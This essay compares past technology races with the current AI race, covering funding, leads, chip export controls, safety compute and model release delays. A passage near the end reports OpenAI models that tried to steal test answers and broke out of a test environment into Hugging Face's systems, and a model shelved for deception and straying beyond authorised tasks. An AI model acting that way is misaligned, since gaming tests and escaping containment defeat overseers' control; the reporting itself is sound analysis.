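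Those payouts came later, so they can't explain why Boeing chose new engines in 2011. Boeing also had less to spare then, since it was losing money on another new plane, the 787. But airlines soon ordered the MAX in large numbers. Lazonick and Mustafa Erdem Sakinç, writing in The American Prospect, count over 2,500 orders by the close of 2012 and put their value at roughly $140 billion. From then on, it could have paid for much more testing.

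Lazonick argues that Boeing's payouts may have left too little money for testing and safety analysis. That is possible, but the most important missing precaution was cheap. Boeing eventually fixed MCAS by making it use both of the sensors already on the plane. The schedule and the promise about training put more pressure on the engineers than any lack of money did.

The first MAX crash did not stop Boeing either. In December 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That same month Boeing's board approved another $20 billion of share buybacks, which it later shelved. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and US airlines could not fly it again for 20 months.

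The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the plane had complied with the rules, and an internal FAA review found no violations. If they were right, Boeing met the legal minimum with almost no margin beyond it, even though it had tens of billions of dollars to spare.

Like Google before ChatGPT, Boeing didn't hurry until a rival threatened its profits. Boeing fits the acceleration hypothesis poorly in one respect, because it gave most of its spare money to shareholders and spent very little of it on moving faster.

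### Waymo, Uber and Cruise

Google began its self-driving car project, now called Waymo, in 2009. For its first decade, the project relied entirely on its parent company for money. The parent earned a profit of about $31 billion in 2018. That year Uber, one of Waymo's main rivals, had an operating loss of about $3 billion, depended on outside investors and was preparing to go public. The carmaker General Motors owned 80% of Cruise, another rival, according to Fortune (2024).

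Google took an expensive precaution early in the race to develop self-driving cars. In 2013 it had a system that could drive on freeways while a person stayed ready to take over. Employees who tried it stopped watching the road, and one fell asleep. Google abandoned the product and decided to develop only cars that needed no driver. This put off any revenue for years, but no rival was close enough to take advantage of the delay.

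Uber's cars were far behind Waymo's by early 2018. Waymo's test cars in California drove about 5,600 miles for each time a person took over, while Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles with its cars in Arizona. The companies drove in different places and counted in different ways, but differences in counting can't fully explain such a large gap. Even so, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

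On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the operator had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. It blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly and supervising its operators badly. Uber had also turned off the car's original emergency braking without fully replacing it, and the NTSB told the Senate that this removed a layer of protection.

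A year after the crash, Toyota, its supplier Denso and the investment fund SoftBank put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit. But Uber sold the unit to another developer, Aurora, at the end of 2020.

Uber fits the prediction that competitors who must soon raise money will be less patient. It also resembles a laggard that gambles, but it doesn't fit Stafford and colleagues' model well, since they expect a competitor that far behind to hold back. Uber may have thought it was closer to Waymo than it was, or its managers may have needed to show investors progress however far ahead Waymo was.

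Cruise is harder to explain by a shortage of money, because General Motors was profitable and spent more than $10 billion on it. By the summer of 2023 Cruise was roughly level with Waymo in San Francisco and was expanding quickly into other cities. Its managers had promised $1 billion in revenue by 2025.

On October 2, 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The next day Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of this for regulators over connections that sometimes failed. Its staff never mentioned the dragging aloud. According to Cruise's summary, a law firm that investigated for the company blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials.

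California withdrew Cruise's permit that month, and the company stopped running its driverless cars across the country. Cruise had a profitable owner, like Waymo, but still treated regulators as an obstacle. That owner, General Motors, was also not willing to fund robotaxis indefinitely, and it ended the programme in December 2024.

That left Waymo well ahead. In February, Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) announced $16 billion in new funding at a valuation of $126 billion. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that Alphabet, Waymo's parent, was due to supply $13 billion of it. Two other rich companies, Tesla and Amazon, are backing rival services.

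Waymo's safety record on ordinary roads is good. By June 2026 its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five areas. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. Luck may have kept the count low, but even two or three times as many crashes would be far fewer than 58. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

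Waymo has done less well on freeways. It paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after cars entered closed construction zones. In June it told the federal regulator about more than a dozen such incidents, and it resumed freeway service later in the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 5, three of its cars drove into another closed construction zone near San Francisco. The next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

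California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. At the end of November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The federal regulator had meanwhile opened an inquiry into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behave around school buses (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

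Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where California has no authority. This may be a safety margin, but Waymo also had commercial reasons, since it needs permission from many governments and trust from passengers. In the months before, Waymo had found a fault, paused, and returned to the freeways with a fix that did not work, even though it had enough money to wait longer. Its reason for hurrying isn't public. It may have been responding to rivals, trying to justify its valuation, or acting on a real belief in the fix.

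### Covid-19 vaccines

Vaccine developers normally build factories only after trials have shown that a vaccine works, because otherwise they may pay to produce something they can't sell. In 2020 the American government took over much of this risk through Operation Warp Speed. By that autumn it had announced more than $10 billion for six vaccine candidates, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Operation Warp Speed aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available in January 2021.

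Suppose a vaccine has a 50% chance of working, its trials take eight months, and building a factory for it also takes eight months and costs $600 million. A company that waits for the trial results before building has doses after 16 months and spends $300 million on factories on average. A company that builds during the trials has doses after eight months but always spends $600 million. The extra $300 million halves the wait without changing the trials.

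A poorly funded company can't afford to lose $600 million on a failed vaccine. It must either wait or save the eight months some other way, most obviously by shortening the trials.

COVID-19 vaccine companies combined some trial phases, ran others at the same time, and started large-scale manufacturing during the trials, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). Pfizer's final trial had about 44,000 participants and Moderna's about 30,000. Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Pfizer took no public money for development, but it had a federal order worth nearly $2 billion.

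Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020 after tests on 76 volunteers, before the large trial had begun. Russia had less money for vaccines than the United States, but it also wanted to be first, as the vaccine's name makes clear. So a shortage of capital may not be the reason it approved the vaccine so early.

Regulation also kept American companies from using their money to take more risks with safety. In October 2020 the Food and Drug Administration asked for at least two months of follow-up on half the participants in a vaccine trial, a requirement that no company could avoid by spending more. The White House had objected to it. AstraZeneca stopped its trial when a participant fell ill, and the American part stayed on hold for more than six weeks while others moved ahead.

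The prize also differed from that in most races because the government had ordered doses from several companies, so the second or third to finish could still expect to sell everything it made. A developer that paused lost some prestige and sales, but not the whole market.

This is the clearest of the five cases in which money bought speed without reducing testing. AI developers can only partly copy the method. Vaccine doses in a warehouse are harmless until injected, so a company can safely produce them before it knows whether they work. An AI model, however, can escape or be stolen before its tests are complete. Compared with training the next model, building data centres or safeguards in advance is more like building a vaccine factory.

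### The five races compared

The table compares what happened with the predictions from the race models and finance theory. "No test" means that the case provides no evidence for or against the prediction.

| Race | More careful when further ahead? | Spare money used for speed? | Hurried by a close rival? | More patient with its own money? | Slower after learning of a danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
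| Atomic bomb | No | Yes | Yes, by one that only seemed close | No test | Unclear |
| Moon | Unclear | Yes, and for ground tests | Yes, in 1968 | No test | Yes, after three deaths |
| 737 MAX | Perhaps, before 2011 | Little; most went to shareholders | Yes | No | Only after two crashes |
| Robotaxis | Waymo in 2013, less clearly in 2026 | Unclear | Perhaps Cruise | Waymo at first, but not Cruise | Partly |
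| Vaccines | No test | Yes, with full trials | Unclear | No test | Yes, under strict rules |

Well-funded leaders most consistently sped up when they thought a rival might beat them. The American bomb project, NASA and Boeing all did this while they had ample money. The evidence that a wide lead makes leaders more cautious is much weaker. Waymo's decision in 2013 is the best example of a leader using its lead for caution, and the bomb project after November 1944 is the best counterexample.

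People remember the Moon race and the 737 MAX because of their triumphs and disasters, and inquiries follow crashes. When a comfortable leader delays a product and nothing goes wrong, there is usually no inquiry, so these cases probably overrepresent leaders that skimped on safety. They also leave out races in which a leader took foolish risks and was lucky, which would bias the sample in the opposite direction.

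Hindsight makes decisions look easier than they were. In April 1967 a reporter could reasonably think that NASA's pause would lose the race, and nobody in Washington knew that the N1 would never fly successfully. Today the pause seems to have done almost no harm to NASA's chances. Conversely, Russia approved Sputnik V before a large trial found it about 92% effective, and the good result doesn't make the early approval wise. The same caution applies to Boeing, since people now read its engineers' warnings about MCAS knowing which ones mattered.

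Factors other than funding affected all five races. The bomb project took place during a war, the vaccine companies faced a strict regulator, and the Soviet Moon programme lost its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, in January 1966. Waymo had started years before Uber and had different managers, so its greater caution can't be attributed to Alphabet's profits alone.

Comparing a competitor with itself at different times removes some of these differences. Boeing was about as rich in August 2011 as in January, but its plans changed completely after a major customer threatened to leave. NASA's budget was much the same before and after the fire, but the deaths changed its conduct. The bomb project's funding was secure before and after the discovery at Strasbourg that Germany was far behind, and the discovery changed very little. Because money stayed roughly constant, these comparisons help show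 how rivals and danger affected conduct, but they can't show what more money would have done.

The vaccine race is the closest example of a change in funding alone, because billions of dollars arrived within a few months while the diseases, companies and scientific methods stayed the same. But the money came with government orders for doses, and a regulator decided when each vaccine was ready.

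## Who has the capital in AI today, and how large are the leads?

By one ranking, the richest AI developer isn't the most advanced. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Anthropic made an operating loss. But in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

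### Rich companies with little cash to spare

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of them spent more than the cash their operations generated. The table combines Fitzgerald's figures for planned spending with free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

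| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |

Microsoft's surplus is partly due to late deliveries of computing capacity, which held its spending about $5 billion below plan. Alphabet's deficit includes a $5.2 billion European fine and the cost of a growing stock of its own AI chips, which it now sells to other companies.

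Alphabet easily covered its $9.1 billion cash shortfall by selling $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the same quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It therefore has excellent access to capital, but less slack than its profits suggest. It already spends more than its businesses generate, and cutting back would mean giving up planned data centres.

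Investors became less patient with this spending in the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on October 29, their largest one-day fall since the company went public, although disappointing advertising revenue may have contributed. Over October and November, an index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, but Anthropic still did so.

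### What Anthropic has raised and promised

Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026) and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (ABC News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). Its net loss that quarter was $23.3 billion (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), mostly from an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares. The operating loss of $567 million better indicates how much money the business needs.

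On November 19, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its IPO, for a total of about $81 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Leading AI companies* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. At that rate, $81 billion would pay for about two years of compute.

But Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so it would have to keep growing just to cover these payments.

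Commitments like these should make a pause expensive, but how expensive depends on what the company pauses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. If Anthropic paused training, it could use many of the idle chips to serve paying customers, and its revenue might rise for a while. Some chips might not be usable this way, since the filing also warns that leased infrastructure may prove poorly suited to the company's needs. Still, the commitments put more pressure on Anthropic to sell its current models than to train the next one.

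OpenAI is private and publishes less about its finances than public companies do. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic is spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, and its spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's.

China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. This comparison understates the resources of a company like Alibaba, because it leaves out a large e-commerce business, but it is a fair sign of how little a specialist developer such as Moonshot can fund from its own sales.

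### Owning chips and using them

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Much of this compute isn't available to the owners' AI labs. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or roughly a third of what Google owned. The rest ran other Google products or served cloud customers, including Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware but rent so much that each probably used more compute than Meta's main AI lab did.

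The next table shows finances, compute and models side by side. The model scores, current as of late May 2026, come from Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests.

| Developer | Finances, third quarter of 2026 | Compute used, December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Model, score and release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No public accounts | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) | GPT-5.5: 158.2, April 2026 |
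| Google DeepMind | Parent had $42 billion in operating cash flow | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 156.6, February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Operating loss of $0.6 billion | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) | Claude Opus 4.7: 156.2, April 2026 |
| Meta | $33 billion in operating cash flow | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) | Muse Spark: 155.1, April 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, which S&P expects to spend more cash than it generates | 0.6 (0.6–0.7) | Grok 4: 147.4, July 2025 |

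SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the lowest score partly because its model is the oldest in the table. Among the other four, ranking by compute gives the same order as ranking by score, but ranking by cash does not. The compute estimates are uncertain, and the true order could be different, but they suggest that a developer's use of chips is a better guide to its position than its owner's wealth.

Microsoft and Amazon are the clearest examples of companies that have the capital but not the lead. Both own enormous numbers of chips and have their own AI labs, but those labs appear much less advanced than Google's and Meta's, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Both companies rent compute to the developers that are ahead.

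### How far apart are the leaders?

GPT-5.5 scored about 2 points more than Claude Opus 4.7 in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so at that pace the lead is roughly two months. Release dates give a similar estimate. Claude Opus 4.7 came out eight weeks after Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first model in the data to reach Opus 4.7's score.

A two-month gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5.5 plausibly scores between 155 and 166, and Claude Opus 4.7 between 153 and 164. By November, Anthropic was ahead on a different measure, Artificial Analysis's index, which fits Amodei's remark that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

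Measuring by release dates also understates a careful leader's lead. If a developer finishes a model and holds it back for six weeks of testing, its measured lead shrinks by six weeks, although its technology is no less advanced. Outsiders could then wrongly conclude that the cautious developer is falling behind.

### How far behind is China?

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now come from Chinese developers, so estimates of how far open models trail closed ones also roughly measure the gap between China and the United States. Evaluators usually find an older American model that performed about as well as a new Chinese one, then count the months between their releases.

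Government testers have made some of these estimates. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a DeepSeek model in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek also published its own estimate, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

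| Estimate by | Laggard | Basis for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | Index of general capabilities | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | The company's own assessment | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
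| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, in October 2026 | Index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |

The estimated gap for a model can depend on the test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI puts less weight on the second result because it comes from fewer tests. But if Chinese models are relatively weaker at long tasks, short tests will understate the gap in the work that matters most for automating research.

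A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the best models improve suddenly. In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the network attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In another test, the best models achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

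Some analysts report the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. Percentages like these can shrink even if the laggard isn't catching up. Suppose a leader scores 60 on a test and a laggard scores 51, a gap of 15%. A year later they score 95 and 90, a gap of about 5%. The laggard could still be as many months behind as before, because the test has become too easy to measure the difference between them.

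The estimates in months are more useful for thinking about delay. Together, they suggest that the best American models are about four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones and about two months apart from each other. An American developer that waits three months is much more likely to lose its place to another American company than to a Chinese one.

### Why money doesn't settle the order

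One reason is that a cloud company can earn more by renting chips to a developer with a popular model than by giving them to a weaker lab of its own. SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Developers also differ in how much they get from their compute. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, while OpenAI used about an eighth as many for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher. Six months after Grok 4's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the training compute. These ratios exaggerate the difference in total cost because training compute leaves out the experiments that precede a final training run, but they still show that a large training budget doesn't guarantee a lead.

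Kimi K2.5 also came later, when Moonshot could learn from other companies' work. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. This lets a laggard benefit from research it could not have afforded. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

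Even a leader that protects its own models well against distillation can lose part of its lead if a rival with similar models protects them poorly. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers turned to Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down on distillation.

### What pressure comes with the money?

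The developers face different pressures on their timetables depending on their main sources of funds. The table lists the pressures from each source, based on the earlier reasoning about sources of capital.

| Developer | Main sources of money | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Parent's profits, now with new shares and debt | Threats to Google's search business, and shareholders worried about spending |
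| Microsoft | Retained profit | Cloud customers waiting for capacity |
| OpenAI | Private investors and sales | The next funding round, and payments for compute it has reserved |
| Anthropic | Sales, public shareholders and leases financed by debt | Fixed payments and quarterly results |
| Meta | Advertising profit | Mild, since its founder controls the votes |
| SpaceXAI | A listed parent and rent from other developers | The parent's other needs for cash |
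| Alibaba | Profits from other businesses | Rivals in cloud computing and shopping |
| Moonshot | Private investors | The next funding round, and access to chips |

Google's position has changed most. It used to be the standard example of a developer that could wait, because it funded itself from retained profit. It can still wait longer than OpenAI, but it now raises tens of billions of dollars in a quarter, which gives outside investors more influence over its plans.

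Anthropic's leases show how much a company can borrow on its prospects. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease for five years, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. The debt Broadcom supports includes $24 billion at 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion it doesn't support pays 8.5%. At 8.5%, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year. Broadcom's support doesn't explain all of the difference, because the lenders it covers are also first in line for repayment.

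Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centres, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if the company renting them for Anthropic stops paying. Google, one of Anthropic's closest and richest rivals, is therefore helping it borrow. Bolton and Scharfstein's model, in which a rich firm tries to cut off a poorer rival's funding, would not predict this. Google helps because it also sells chips and computing power, and Anthropic is a large customer.

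### Widening a lead by restricting chips

Export controls are meant to widen the American lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips. They weaken the link between capital and compute, since even a well-funded Chinese company can't legally buy all the chips it wants.

The best evidence that US chip controls work comes from Moonshot, which trains partly on computing power outside China. It usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that tighter controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Both figures are forecasts. A nine-month lag would be much longer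 than Epoch AI's average of four months, but only slightly longer than CAISI's estimate of eight.

Controls could matter more during a slowdown than the current gap suggests. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the important question is how the gap would change if American developers slowed down. Some Chinese capability is home-grown, and some comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other American sources. If American developers stopped producing better models, Chinese developers would eventually run out of new ones to copy and have to rely more on their own compute. They would then catch up more slowly, like the follower in Gan's two-country model.

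One argument against chip controls is that Chinese companies have adapted to them by becoming more efficient, renting chips abroad and copying American models. By several measures, the gap narrowed while controls were in force. This doesn't prove that controls failed, because the gap might have narrowed faster without them. But it suggests that chip controls would achieve more if combined with better protection against copying.

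Controls could also make the race more dangerous by increasing enmity, if they convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to keep China permanently behind. Stafford and colleagues expect a hostile laggard to cut corners on safety when it is within reach of the leader, and a gap of four to eight months may well be close enough.

Even if controls doubled the American lead over China, they might not give any one American company much more room to be careful, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be about two months apart. The companies could use the extra time only if they slowed down together or the government made them slow down.

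## What have the best-funded AI developers done with their resources and leads?

The leading American developers are about two months apart, so none of them can wait long without risking its place. Some have held models back anyway. Here, a precaution by any developer counts as a safety margin only if the developer gave up money or time for it and no customer, court or official forced it to.

### How much compute goes to safety?

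In 2023, OpenAI promised its alignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by that July, spread over four years. The promise was smaller than it sounded because the amount was fixed while OpenAI's total compute was growing quickly. If the total tripled in each of the next two years, the promised chips would have been about 2% of it by 2025.

People who spoke to Fortune in May 2024 said that the team didn't get even that much, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. A shortage of capital doesn't explain this well, since Microsoft had agreed to invest billions of dollars in OpenAI the year before. But the supply of chips was limited even for a company with that much money, and the team had to compete for them with colleagues who were building products. Although OpenAI was a well-funded leader at the time, it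 put speed first.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan uses Anthropic's stock-market filing to calculate that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026.

That 73% covers capability research, the training of new models, safety research, employees' own use of Claude and free users. It doesn't measure safety, because a company could reach the same share with a lot of safety research or none. The figure is also not unusual. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025.

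Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. If all the compute not used to serve paying customers went to research, safety's share of total compute would be about 4%, or less if free users took a large part. The 6% estimate comes from best-effort labels for a single week, and labelling is difficult because one experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

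An estimate for one week also can't show a trend. Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion, four times as much, in the same quarter of 2026. Safety compute would have had to quadruple to keep the same share of the total. If it only doubled, Anthropic's safety budget would have grown while its share halved, as the acceleration hypothesis predicts. Outsiders can't check whether this happened until Anthropic publishes the same estimate for several periods.

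Gan also argues that Anthropic probably sells less computing power than customers would buy, because it wants to keep more for research. The filing describes the company as "first and foremost a research lab". Anthropic gives up income this way, but most of what it gets in return is capability, so sacrificing revenue for a lead does not necessarily make a company's AI development safer.

In Gan's main scenario, a lab that puts 5% of its compute into safety faces a 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising the share to 14.8% lowers the chance to 58% but leaves customers worse off. If the lab instead starts at about 26% and later returns to 5%, customers lose no more than they would at 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 52% because early safety work also protects later models.

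Whether a lab should take extra safety compute from research or from its customers depends on how much it already spends on research. Using Anthropic's 2026 accounts, Gan concludes that Anthropic should take it from capability research. That conclusion could reverse if free users and employees account for much of the 73%. Spending more on safety is a weak substitute for slowing down. In Gan's racing model, three labs that each spent 25% of their compute on safety would still face a 54% chance of catastrophe if they kept racing.

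There is even less evidence about staffing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Many had resigned, so the company may not have decided to cut the work.

*How much of AI labs research is safety* reports that safety's share of Anthropic's published output has clearly fallen. The data, described in *Safety blogs*, cover 86 Anthropic posts, 59 OpenAI posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. A language model sorted them by title alone. The fall could mean that Anthropic does relatively less safety research, or that it now has more products to write about.

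### Holding models back

The next table lists the best-known delays, including two that the government imposed.

| Decision | Developer's position at the time | Who decided | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests GPT-4 before release, 2022–23 | Well ahead | OpenAI | About six months |
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected users, April 2026 | Ahead | Anthropic | Sales of its best model |
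| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5, mid-2026 | At or near the front | US government | Several weeks |
| OpenAI restricts GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | At or near the front | US government | A later full release |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Probably just behind | OpenAI | Two to seven weeks |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November 2026 | Narrowly ahead | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

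OpenAI's history fits the prediction that a leader becomes less patient as its rivals catch up. The company spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, when no competitor was selling a model as good. By April 2025, OpenAI had much more money but a smaller lead, and the Financial Times reported that testers sometimes had only days to examine a new model.

OpenAI was also releasing models more often, so each was a smaller step, and it said that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Still, this comparison is within a single company whose capital and lead moved in opposite directions, and its testing time moved in the same direction as its lead.

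Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent example of a leader limiting a model's release. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, but gave it only to selected organisations, many of which maintain important software. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix them before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic was also ahead of its rivals. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from one of Anthropic's charts that Mythos Preview scored about 161 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, 8 points more than the company's best model from two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 158 later in April. If the scores are comparable, Anthropic was roughly two months ahead. However, rankings of publicly available models put Anthropic behind OpenAI.

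It is harder to say what Anthropic gave up. It lost public sales of Mythos Preview, but it was already short of chips and could use the computing power to serve other customers. Limiting access also made the model harder for rivals to copy. Anthropic kept developing its next models, so it could keep its technological lead. A leader can give up much less by withholding a finished model than by pausing research.

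The government forced the two delays in mid-2026, so they reveal little about the companies' own caution. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to postpone its full release. Because the government restricted both companies, each lost less ground to the other than it would have by waiting alone.

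In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, trying to steal the answers to a test, had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

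OpenAI was not clearly in the lead when it slowed down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in mid-September that Anthropic was winning the race. The theory that only the leader has enough of a margin to be careful would not predict OpenAI's decision. The perceived danger explains it better, because OpenAI had just seen what its agents could do, and another incident could have been very expensive. NASA and Boeing also slowed down after accidents, though Boeing did so only after a second one.

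The decision also goes against the prediction that a company will be least willing to delay just before it raises money. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors that same week, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors may have been more worried about another break-in than about a late model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said he would delay selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". If that was his real reason, he expected public shareholders to make caution harder.

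OpenAI ended up losing little, though it could not have been sure of that in September. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and that month GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Anthropic's delay in November fits the slack hypothesis better than OpenAI's does, because Anthropic had a narrow lead and was about to raise roughly $81 billion in its public offering. It is also the only entry in the table in which a company chose to delay training a model, not just releasing one. But the offering also gave Anthropic a reason to look responsible, and one delay can't show whether that or the money mattered more.

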